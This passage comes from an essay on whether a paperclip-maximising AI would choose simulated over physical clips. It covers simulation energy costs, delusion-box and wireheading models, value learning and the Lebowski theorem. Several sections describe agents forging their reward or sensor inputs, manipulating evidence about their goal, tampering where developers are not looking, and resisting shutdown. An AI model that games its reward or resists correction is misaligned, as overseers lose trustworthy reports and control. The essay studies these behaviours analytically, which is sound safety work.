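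Real simulations are far above even this minimum. Molecular-dynamics programs, which follow the motion of individual atoms, repeatedly calculate the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours, work out its acceleration, and update its velocity and position. For metals they often use the embedded-atom method, in which an atom's energy depends on its distance from each neighbour and on the electron density around it. Each atom has dozens of neighbours within range, so the program does far more work than overwriting 100 bits.

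Bu and Fan (2026, *Wisevolve Potential Engine*) tested their own software on one graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090. It simulated about five million copper atoms with the embedded-atom method at 605 million atom-steps per second, where one atom-step moves one atom forward by one femtosecond. With a machine-learned model of the forces, which can capture more complicated interactions, it ran at 110 million. They did not measure power, but the card is rated at 575 watts, which implies about a microjoule per atom-step for the embedded-atom method.

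If iron behaves like copper here, simulating the whole paperclip for one femtosecond would take about 10¹⁶ joules and keep a single card busy for more than half a million years. Simulating a full second would take 10³¹ joules, more than the Sun emits in seven hours. The table below compares these figures with those for the other two models, leaving out upkeep and the energy needed to build the computer.

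| One-gram paperclip | Data written | Minimum energy at 300 K without reversible computing | Approximate energy with present technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 2 bits | 6 × 10⁻²¹ J | 10⁻⁹ J |
| Geometric model | 10 megabytes | 2 × 10⁻¹³ J | 10⁻³ J |
| Every atom, one femtosecond | 1.1 × 10²⁴ bits | 3 × 10³ J | 10¹⁶ J |
| Every atom, one second | 1.1 × 10³⁹ bits | 3 × 10¹⁸ J | 10³¹ J |
| Steel clip made from ore | none | 7 × 10³ J | 2 × 10⁴ J |

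Specialised hardware is more energy-efficient. A team from three American national laboratories and the chip company Cerebras used a processor the size of a silicon wafer and assigned each atom its own core. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*, the team simulated 800,000 tantalum atoms at 699,000 steps per second, with one to two orders of magnitude better energy efficiency than conventional machines. Even with a hundredfold saving, simulating the paperclip would still take about 10²⁹ joules per simulated second. The chip can simulate 300 microseconds of atomic motion in a day, so it would need nine years to simulate one second for a speck of metal far too small to see.

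### The largest simulations of matter

The largest molecular-dynamics run appears to be one of 3.02 × 10¹³ atoms, which Chu and colleagues reported in 2021 and claimed as a world record. It used about four fifths of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. They study how neutrons damage the steel of nuclear reactors, and most of their tests used pure iron, so the simulated material is unusually close to that of a paperclip. The previous large run they cite had 2.1 × 10¹³ particles and used a simpler force law that is unsuitable for metals. Chu and colleagues simulated about sixty times as many atoms as a later run on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier machine, which had nearly half a trillion and which the laboratory has described as the largest system ever modelled.

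Thirty trillion iron atoms weigh about three billionths of a gram and would form a cube seven thousandths of a millimetre across. A one-gram paperclip has more than 300 million times as many atoms. The collisions in such studies also end within tens of picoseconds (a picosecond is 10⁻¹² seconds), so the runs need to simulate only that much time.

Simulations that describe the forces more accurately have covered fewer atoms. *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy* (Suo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.62 trillion atoms, using machine-learned forces that come close to the results of quantum calculations. The program kept 87% of its efficiency when the number of accelerator chips rose from one to 45,000 and the number of atoms grew in proportion, so a larger machine doesn't reduce the chip time needed per atom. Calculating the behaviour of the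 electrons directly is harder still, and *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this for 100 million atoms.

Generality also limits the size of a simulation. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) reports that the record runs with machine-learned forces, such as one with 20 billion carbon atoms, each used a model trained for one material. UMA, a general-purpose model that handles molecules, metals and catalysts without retraining, can fit only tens of thousands of atoms on each node of a supercomputer. A simulated steel clip will rust in salt water and dissolve in acid only if the programmer uses a model that includes the chemistry, whereas a real clip needs no extra preparation.

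### Vazza's estimates for the Earth and the universe

The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, made the same kind of calculation for much larger objects. He wanted to test the idea that our own world is a simulation, and concluded that no universe with physics like ours could run it. His starting point is the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a region of radius R and total energy E can hold to

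I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. He then multiplies the number of bits by the Landauer bound at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space. This is over a hundred times lower than the bound at room temperature.

| Object | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to encode it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
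| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² J |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J |

Vazza estimates that the visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, so it could not come close to encoding a copy of itself in this way. The energy needed for the Earth is comparable to what would be released by converting an entire globular cluster, which has several hundred thousand stars, into energy. (Vazza's summary table lists 3.0 × 10⁵² joules for the Earth, but his text and formula both give about 2.6 × 10⁵².) The low-resolution Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

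The "low resolution" simulation still requires detail more than ten trillion times finer than the width of an atom. Vazza chose this scale to match the wavelength of the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected, and he required it everywhere inside the planet because neutrinos pass right through.

Vazza rules out the low-resolution simulation of Earth because it would run too slowly. He sets the time step at 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, the time light takes to cross the smallest detail, and assumes that every step needs a few operations on every bit. The fastest computer he considers, a microscopic black hole, would need 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 1.3 million years, to simulate one second. (Vazza printed 14 million years, which seems to be an error.) Running the simulation in real time would take more power than all the stars in the visible universe produce.

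Vazza's arithmetic is mostly sound, but several of the assumptions are doubtful, starting with the use of the Bekenstein bound. The bound gives the most information that any arrangement of matter with a given size and energy could hold, not the amount needed to describe the actual arrangement. For a one-gram paperclip three centimetres long, it comes to about 4 × 10³⁸ bits, more than 10¹⁴ times as many as a model with 100 bits per atom would need. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the same model would need about 10⁵² bits for the whole planet, more than twenty orders of magnitude below Vazza's figure for full resolution.

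His low-resolution estimate has a further problem. He divides the number of bits for the full-resolution Earth by the ratio between the area of his smallest detail and the area of a square one Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) on each side. But the full-resolution number comes from the Earth's energy and radius, through a formula that doesn't include the Planck length. The division would make sense if that number came from counting Planck-length squares on the Earth's surface. The result is close to an atom-level estimate, but that looks like luck.

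Vazza also treats the Landauer bound as the energy needed to encode information, when it applies only to erasing information. He acknowledges that reversible computing exists but says erasure is unavoidable for operations such as AND and for correcting errors. Bennett's method avoids erasure in operations such as AND. Correcting errors does take energy, but the amount depends on how often errors occur, and there is no reason to think every bit needs correcting at every step.

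In answering objections, Vazza says that if the simulation could somehow handle neutrinos with a time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, which he says is about the shortest interval anyone has measured, his black hole would need between a minute and a few hours to simulate one second. The power needed to keep up with real time would then be astronomically large but "not entirely impossible". He also accepts that physics places no obvious limit on simulating a single person's brain and feeding it a consistent hallucination. He thinks the limits return as soon as several people share a world and do experiments in it.

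That exception considerably narrows his conclusion, which applies to a simulator that computes the whole planet in uniform detail, whether or not anything depends on it. If the simulator can supply the neutrinos only where somebody has built a detector, we can infer little from the estimate about how much energy it needs.

### How much physical detail is redundant?

Some argue that simulation can take far fewer resources than these figures suggest because most physical detail is redundant. *Simulation Inferences*, which predates Vazza's paper, calls simulating the Earth one particle at a time "brute force", a programming term for a method that works but wastes effort. Alternatives include lazy evaluation, which means computing a detail only when something else depends on it, and caching, which means storing a result for reuse. The essay's example is Hashlife, a program for Conway's Game of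 Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. Hashlife stores what each pattern turns into and looks it up when the pattern appears again, so it can skip huge numbers of steps on a repetitive grid.

A memory with n bits cannot represent every state of a system with n + 1 bits. This means a simulator must be at least as large as what it simulates only if it has to handle every possible state. A paperclip maximiser needs to simulate only paperclips, and almost none of the ways of arranging 10²² iron atoms are paperclips.

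Lazy evaluation suits a paperclip well because a clip lying on a shelf doesn't change noticeably from hour to hour. A program can store its shape, temperature and stiffness, and compute a change only when something bends it. It then no longer needs the 10¹⁵ updates per second or the 10²² separate atoms. Exact caching would help less. The atoms of an iron crystal form a repeating lattice, but at room temperature each one is slightly out of place in a different way, so no two neighbourhoods are quite alike unless the programmer ignores the vibration. Most of the reduction in computation therefore comes from giving up accuracy, rather than from finding a more efficient way to compute the same result.

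Emulators, programs that imitate old game consoles, need more computing power the more accurate they are. According to *Simulation Inferences*, an early emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System ran on a 25-megahertz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate and some games had to be modified to work. A much more accurate one needs a 1,600-megahertz processor. An emulation of the 1972 game *Pong* that simulates individual transistors manages at most ten frames per second on a 3,000-megahertz processor. That level of detail is necessary for studying the circuit but not for playing the game.

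In *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to predict how a nuclear reactor's steel vessel becomes brittle over 40 to 60 years. Engineers' usual models cover the whole vessel and its working life by replacing the atoms with fitted rules. But the damage begins when individual atoms move out of place, and the rules are hard to check under the conditions inside a reactor.

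Atomistic kinetic Monte Carlo keeps the atoms but skips their vibrations and computes only their occasional jumps from one site to another. Researchers have used it to simulate around 10¹⁵ atoms, many more than molecular dynamics has reached. Even so, Han and colleagues estimate that simulating one year of the steel's service would take about 30 years on a leading supercomputer. Larger samples take longer to simulate because more atoms are ready to jump, so each computed jump covers less time.

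Their own system uses machine learning to choose jumps that lead to lasting changes, instead of computing the many that soon reverse. On a single graphics processor it ran between 162 and 452 times as fast as the standard method. For the full vessel, they divide the steel into blocks, simulate a small sample of the atoms in each, and adjust the sample size to trade accuracy against computing time. The redundancy argument applies here because one piece of steel is statistically much like the piece beside it. It applies only in part, since the researchers still had to simulate some atoms to learn when the steel would crack.

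In earlier work, Vazza found that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe the statistical evolution of the cosmic web, the network of galaxies and gas that runs through the visible universe. That is 108 orders of magnitude less than his limit for the universe as a whole, an even larger gap. He correctly points out that an error-free simulation at every scale would need far more bits, but whether anyone needs such a simulation depends on its purpose.

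The resource premise therefore holds in some cases and fails in others, even for something as simple as a paperclip. By the algebra in the first section, simulation yields more utility when a simulated clip counts for more than S/P of a steel one. With present technology and no upkeep, S/P is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the geometric model, so an optimiser that values such clips at even a millionth of steel ones gains more by simulating them. After a year in server memory, the ratio is about 1.6, and making steel clips is better even if the optimiser values both kinds equally. If the simulation must include the vibration of every atom for just one second, S/P is at least 10¹⁴ on any computer that erases each state at room temperature. Nearly all of the difference between these cases comes from the detail that the simulation omits, so no one can say whether simulating takes fewer resources without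 knowing which details the utility function requires.

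## Formal models of when an agent chooses the simulation

A small budget model shows how the resources needed for a simulated clip combine with its weight in the utility function. The model is only an illustration and does not come from a published paper.

An agent has a budget B of some resource, such as energy. A physical clip costs cₚ and a simulated clip costs cₛ, including upkeep. The utility function counts a simulated clip as a fraction α of a physical one, so α is the quantity that the first section called w. The agent chooses xₚ physical clips and xₛ simulated ones to maximise

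U = xₚ + αxₛ, where cₚxₚ + cₛxₛ ≤ B.

As before, the agent puts its whole budget into simulation if α is greater than cₛ/cₚ, and into steel if α is smaller.

Suppose the agent has 20 megajoules of energy, enough to make 1,000 one-gram clips from ore or to write about 25 billion geometric models of a clip to memory. Then cₛ/cₚ is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ before upkeep. If α = 1, the agent simulates, because its utility function gives simulated and physical clips equal weight. It would do the same if a simulated clip took only slightly less energy than a physical one.

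If α = 0, the 25 billion simulated clips add nothing, so the agent makes 1,000 steel ones. It would do the same even if simulation used no resources.

A small α can have much the same effect as an α of 1. At α = 10⁻⁶ the simulated clips are worth 25,000 steel ones, so the agent gives up steel entirely, even though a designer comparing single clips would hardly notice the simulated one's value. At α = 10⁻⁸ they are worth only 250, and the agent sticks to steel until computing becomes four times cheaper. So a fall in the cost of computing can change the agent's choice for any α above zero, but never if α is exactly zero.

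The model also assumes that more clips always add utility. If the agent's goal is to have 500 clips and no more, it can make them all from steel with half its energy budget. Simulating them would save energy, but that helps the agent only if spare energy makes success more certain.

### The delusion box

The value of α normally follows from what the agent's utility function takes as input, not from a number the designers set directly. The published models are mostly about this relationship. Many of them start from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards any program that contradicts what it has observed. It then takes the action with the greatest expected reward, where the reward is a number included in each observation. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists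 can use it to work out what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau (2011) later formalised a similar idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces an observation, and a delusion box, which can alter the observation before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that ignores the inner environment and always sends a picture of a full warehouse.

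The delusion box simulates sensory input and needs only as much detail as the sensors pick up. An uncompressed twelve-megapixel picture takes about 36 megabytes whether it shows one paperclip or a warehouse full of them. If utility depends only on the picture, the agent doesn't have to trade fidelity against computation, because the simulation that fills the frame with the least computation also satisfies the goal completely.

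Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without one. Programming the box to report 1 is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since the argument generously grants the agent full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

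P > 1/(2 − r).

The agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91% sure if it earns 0.9. The agent can become as sure as it needs to be by exploring. The formula includes only the reward from each course of action, so this agent would use the box even if honest work were effortless.

Time does matter to the goal-seeking agent, which gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal. The utility halves with each step of delay. If the box can produce the right observations in n steps and honest work takes m, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. With three steps for the box and ten for honest work, a probability of 1/128 is enough. This is very close to the argument that an agent chooses simulation because it uses fewer resources, with time as the scarce resource. The argument works here because the utility function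 assigns the same utility to forged and genuine observations, which amounts to an α of 1.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It would make many errors while learning a complicated environment, but it can program the box to send a sequence it already knows. So it too uses the box, and as a result can no longer observe the environment. The reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, only needs to forge the reward and can keep observing everything else.

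The knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use the box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more of the programs that might describe the world, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it forged itself, because they contain no surprises. This counts against the idea that any goal about signals leads to self-deception, since the agent's utility depends entirely on its history of actions and observations.

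Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an ideal version that already knows the true environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a proof for an agent that can rewire its reward channel, after which every reward is larger than any it could have earned legitimately. An optimal reward-maximiser does so because each term in its total becomes larger. This conclusion is close to the assumption. The proof shows what maximising reward implies, but not whether anybody will build an agent that maximises reward.

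### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from what the agent believes about the world instead of directly from what it observes. The agent first infers the program q that best explains its history of actions and observations, h. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the hidden states inside that model, and the sum runs over all such histories. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has not looked into its warehouse for a week. Its model gives a 90% chance that the warehouse still holds 1,000 clips and a 10% chance that thieves have emptied it. The utility is then 900. If the agent now sends its own camera a picture of a full warehouse, the figure stays at 900, because the model includes the camera and the agent knows where the picture came from.

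In one of two small examples Hibbard worked out, an agent can observe a switch that is on or off, keeps its position for four steps, and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position, and it can overwrite its own sensor with any reading it likes. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, which averages 0.875. If it permanently overwrote its sensor, it would be guessing blind and would average 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

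Hibbard acknowledged that these examples are not a proof for agents in general. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would need no further observations, so it would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself. The method also requires a model good enough to act on. Hibbard (2013) replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

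In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) divide the state of the world into an inner state and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, an action's expected utility is the sum, over inner states, of each state's probability multiplied by its utility. The delusion does not appear in this sum, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its sensors.

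Defining an agent's utility over the state of the world does not by itself prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter describe a utility function that takes the complete state of the world as input but scores it by the reward that a tampered sensor reports. An agent with that function would wirehead.

These results don't rule out simulated clips, because a computer full of them is part of the inner state, and an agent with an accurate model knows what the computer contains. Hibbard's utility function starts as a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, which the agent matches to structures in its learned model. If the specification of a paperclip also matches a data structure in a computer, then α is above zero, and the agent can fill its memory with simulated clips without deceiving itself.

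*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, which interferes with the measurement, from other kinds of reward hacking, which exploit a measure that works as designed but captures the designer's intention poorly. Simulated clips that satisfy a loose specification are reward hacking without wireheading, so the remedy is a better specification. Protecting the sensors would change nothing.

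Hibbard's remarks about his own mind suggest an α near zero. He writes that watching a film updates his model of make-believe worlds, which plays a very different role in his motives from his model of the real world. But he is describing a person, and the mathematics would apply equally well to an agent that valued both real and make-believe worlds.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) made the agent part of the environment that computes it. The utility function can then be defined over the whole environment and need not appear inside the agent. One of their examples is an agent in Conway's Game of Life whose utility is the number of live cells on the entire grid.

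α can be zero even in a world made of computation. Enthusiasts have built patterns in the Game of Life that simulate the game itself, using a block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells for each simulated cell. An agent that maximises live cells could run such a simulation and fill the simulated grid with live cells. Its utility would still depend only on the number of live cells in the original grid, so the simulated ones would add nothing.

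### Judging a plan by the present utility function

Omohundro's chess robot would resist a change to its goal because it judges the change by its current goal, and an optimiser can judge tampering in the same way. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make steel clips can run its factory and make a million clips, write 10⁵⁵ into its progress counter, or rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 10⁵⁵. Its current utility function assigns a million to running the factory and zero to the other two plans, because neither produces any clips. After the rewrite, the machine would score its situation at 10⁵⁵, but that later score does not affect the present decision.

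Hibbard proved a version of this. His agent chooses an action and also a policy (a rule for choosing later actions), so it is free to turn itself into a different agent. He evaluates every policy with the original utility function:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × the expected value of what follows,

where π is the policy and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that switching to another policy would be strictly better at some point. The original policy already picks the best available action and successor at every point, so it would already have taken whatever made the other policy better, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore has no reason to replace itself.

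The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement, that its discount factor stays constant, and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. Real machines don't meet the last condition, and Hibbard accepted that an agent might make a mistake or other agents might corrupt it.

The result implies that an agent will preserve whatever goal it already has, including a goal about signals. As Ring and Orseau point out, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, would still use the delusion box. Forging a picture doesn't alter a utility function that rewards pictures. So the argument is a reason to expect an agent to keep its present α, but not to expect that α to be zero.

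### Agents that have to learn the goal

So far the utility function has been fixed from the start. Writing one for a vague goal is difficult, and Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that the agent should learn it instead. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and changes their probabilities as it gathers evidence. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online post, explains that the agent weights each possible future by the probabilities it would give those functions if that future came about. In symbols, the value of an action a is

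V(a) = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(u | h) u(h),

where h is a complete future history of actions and observations and u is a candidate utility function.

This rule makes sense if the evidence has not been manipulated. But the agent's actions affect what evidence it will see, and the formula gives a high value to a history that supports an easily satisfied utility function. The agent may then have a reason to steer the evidence towards such a function. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some kinds of agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

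In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, an agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. The true utility function assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to a loss. A rival function also assigns 0 to the neutral position but +1 to a loss. The agent initially gives the true function a probability of 2/3 and the rival 1/3, and it expects the reward it receives to show which is correct.

The agent could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to read +1. A reward of +1 for losing is consistent only with the rival utility function, so the agent would be certain that losing had been the goal all along. By the agent's own rule, this plan is worth 1 and the neutral position is worth 0. The agent's utility functions concern the state of the board, so the earlier result about inner states applies to them. The agent still tampers with its sensor because changing its evidence about the goal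 is easier than achieving the more probable goal. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent of this kind assigns actions the same values as an ordinary reward-maximiser.

Their solution restricts which actions the agent may take. For every state that an action could lead to, the agent predicts its reward twice, first using everything it knows, including the condition of its sensors, and then using only its current beliefs about which utility function is correct. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions match. Rigging the sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to see +1, whereas under its beliefs about the goal, +1 has a probability of only 1/3.

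With this restriction, the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(u) u(s),

where the sum runs over states s and candidate functions u. The probabilities of the functions are now the ones the agent had before acting, so it cannot raise the value of a plan by changing its own mind. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter ran a toy model with five inner states, four possible sensor conditions and ten candidate utility functions. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3. A reward-maximiser always chose to fix its sensor at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

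The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and the authors left longer sequences for later work. The designer must also first make the agent's two sets of beliefs consistent, for example by finding some states in which the sensor is certainly sound. The restriction removes the incentive to tamper, but tampering is still possible. In the chess example, a change that makes every reward read as zero passes the test.

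The same weakness could affect a paperclip maximiser that learns from its operators whether simulated clips count. If α is uncertain and the operators express approval by pressing a button, the machine could run billions of simulated clips and press the button itself. Its evidence would then support an α of 1. So the resources that simulation saves could influence the goal after all, because they give a learning agent a motive to conclude that simulated clips count.

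### The Lebowski theorem

In a tongue-in-cheek tweet about wireheading, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function", according to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The post also quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever machine compares doing its task with getting out of it and picks whichever is easier.

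The budget model can represent this claim by letting cₚ be the cost of the task and cₛ the cost of hacking the reward. The theorem assumes that α is 1, so a forged reward is worth as much as an earned one. The system then changes a number in a computer instead of converting a planet into paperclips, because changing the number is easier.

An optimiser avoids effort only when the effort uses up something it could use to get more utility, so calling physical production "harder" than simulation can mislead. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box because forged rewards are larger than earned ones, rather than to save effort.

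The standard rebuttal is that a system judges hacking by its present goal. If the goal is to have paperclips, hacking the paperclip counter is worth nothing, however easy it is. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* accepts that today's reinforcement-learning agents might hijack their reward, but focuses on future systems with utility functions over states of affairs. An intelligent system does not have to be a reward maximiser. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to define optimal policies for a general class of utility functions in AIXI's framework, so even an agent as idealised as AIXI could have a goal other than reward.

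Defenders of the theorem answer that this assumes the system has the goal its designers intended. The designers rewarded it for a measurable stand-in, such as a counter reading, and it may understand that they meant something else without having any reason to care. Defenders also call their critics inconsistent, because the critics often say that it is extremely difficult to give a machine a reliable goal such as "do no harm". If so, it should also be difficult to give it a goal about paperclips so exact that no forgery or loophole will satisfy it.

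I think the charge of inconsistency is only partly fair.

The usual worry about a paperclip maximiser is that it can have a stable goal about the world that is still the wrong goal. But anyone who takes for granted that the machine's idea of a paperclip will exclude every substitute that is easier to produce is making an unsupported assumption.

A subtler version of the theorem, which doesn't involve hacking, is that a system will take the easiest route to its goal that its utility function doesn't rule out. Simulating paperclips is one such route if α is above zero. Another is for a paperclip maximiser to conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop. Bostrom's wording rules this out because his machine maximises paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect, but it is hard to be sure that a designer has ruled out every such route.

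The formal models suggest that a machine that has hacked its own reward could have good reason to gather resources and remove threats, although some people take the theorem as reassurance that it might leave everyone else alone. Ring and Orseau considered agents whose code is part of the environment, so that the environment can alter it. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the forged reward lasts only as long as the code does. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise shows that an optimal agent resists being switched off whenever continuing to run has a higher value.

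A more modest hope is that systems will hack their rewards early in training, before they are capable enough to be dangerous. But developers would probably notice that such a system was useless and try again with a better-protected reward.

### Which goal training produces

The theorem and its rebuttal apply to different goals, as the table shows. Each entry gives whether the action raises utility.

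| What utility depends on | Changing the counter | Forging the camera picture | Running simulated clips | Making steel clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter reading | Yes | Only if the counter uses the camera | Only if the counter includes them | Yes |
| Camera picture | No | Yes | Only if a screen shows them to the camera | Yes |
| Steel clips in the world | No | No | No | Yes |
| Steel or simulated clips in the world | No | No | Yes | Yes |

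Bach's prediction is plausible for goals about the counter or the picture, and the rebuttal works for goals about clips in the world. But an optimiser will keep simulated clips as its final product, without fooling itself, only if it has the goal in the last row. Neither the theorem nor the rebuttal gives a reason to expect that specific goal.

Training might not distinguish between these goals. If a system can't reach its counter or camera during training, it earns the same reward for making steel clips whichever of the four goals it has. The goals lead to different behaviour only later, when the system gains access to its sensors or to a large computer. If it can tamper with its sensors during training and nobody notices, the extra reward reinforces tampering and favours a goal about signals. If developers penalise the tampering they catch, they may produce a system with a goal about the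 world, or one that tampers where they aren't looking.

Training could also produce a goal about something in the world that happened to correlate with reward. A system trained to win at chess might come to value winning positions and fill its computers with simulations of the final move. This would be a world-state goal with a high α that nobody chose. Such a goal seems the most likely way for the claim about simulation to come true.

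*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stronger pressure to maximise a single value makes a system more likely to exploit shortcuts that raise its measurable output, such as the number of paperclips produced. Capping the reward may not prevent this. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that trained agents wireheaded even though their reward was provably capped and solving the task was the optimal policy in every setting checked, so a proof about optimal agents does not necessarily hold for trained ones. A modest penalty for the action that reset the agents' needs made them solve the task again.

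## Philosophical arguments on whether a simulated thing is the thing itself

Designers could make simulated paperclips count by adding a clause to the utility function, but they would not need to if a simulated paperclip were a paperclip. A paperclip maximiser could then fill its memory with them, and α would be 1 without anybody having chosen that value. Philosophers have argued for decades about when a simulation of something is also an example of it, mostly because they wanted to know whether a computer could have a mind.

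### Searle's storm

In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), the philosopher John Searle argued that no simulation is enough to duplicate the original, however good the technology. Programmers can simulate any process they can describe formally, and his examples include the flow of money in the British economy and a warehouse fire in East London. Nobody supposes that the simulated fire will burn a house down, or that "a computer simulation of a storm will leave us all wet". Searle thought it just as odd to suppose that a simulated mind would think. But storms and fires are easy cases, and they can't show that every simulation falls short of the real thing.

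In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1981), three students argue about a simulated hurricane. Chris, who studies physics, points out that the machine room doesn't flood and no wind tears the computer apart. Sandy, a philosophy student, answers that a detailed enough program could include people on the ground, who would experience the wind and rain just as we do. Chris replies that the hurricane may seem wet to those people but will never be genuinely wet.

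Sandy also has a reply that doesn't depend on simulated people. The simulated hurricane breaks links between data structures and changes many variables. Sandy calls this real devastation, visible to anyone who decodes the memory properly. Chris objects that by this standard anything could be a hurricane if decoded suitably. The students notice that scientists do stretch words like this, since astronomers speak of quakes on neutron stars. But Sandy wavers, and at one point admits that calling a simulated hurricane a hurricane is "pretty silly".

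If the people in a simulated rainstorm have minds, they will feel wet, even though the street outside the computer stays dry. An optimiser that wants people to feel rain could therefore use a simulation, but one that wants to end a physical drought could not. A simulated storm that wets somebody also takes more computation than a weather model without people, because it requires at least one simulated mind. The argument then depends on whether that mind is real. Similarly, a simulated paperclip can hold simulated paper for a simulated clerk, but it can't hold physical paper.

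### Chalmers's test

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test that distinguishes simulating a storm from simulating a mind. Every system has a causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. The changes he allows include moving, stretching or squashing the system, and replacing small parts with others that do the same local job. The links between parts can also be replaced, as when an engineer swaps a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one.

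A single counterexample shows that a property is not invariant. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is not flying. If a surgeon gradually replaced a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop digesting because it could not break down food. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if somebody squashes it into a sphere or fills it with peanut butter.

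The test applies to computers because a running program is a physical process. Suppose a simulation has a separate piece of memory for each relevant part of the original, and these pieces affect one another as the original parts do. The computer then has the same causal topology, and so it has every property that depends on that topology alone. It can represent other properties without having them. (A computer that simulates a furnace does warm the room, but it would warm the room about as much if it simulated a refrigerator.)

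The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. The rock passes through a series of physical states, and an observer can label the first as the program's first state, the next as its second, and so on. If such labels were enough, an optimiser could claim to have simulated a trillion chess games by relabelling one rock. Chalmers therefore needed a strict definition of running a computation.

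Chalmers answered that the steps have to be reliable, meaning that if the system had been in a different state, it would have moved to whatever state the program specifies for that case. Neither the rock nor a recording meets this condition. A film of a chess game shows the right positions in the right order, but if somebody altered one frame, the next would stay the same.

This condition may rule out some of the shortcuts that reduce the computation a simulation needs. Hashlife, the program that looks up stored patterns in the Game of Life, reaches the right final grid, but it is doubtful whether it runs the steps it skips. That doesn't matter if the optimiser values only the final grid, but if it values something that belongs to the process, as thinking may, it might have to compute every step.

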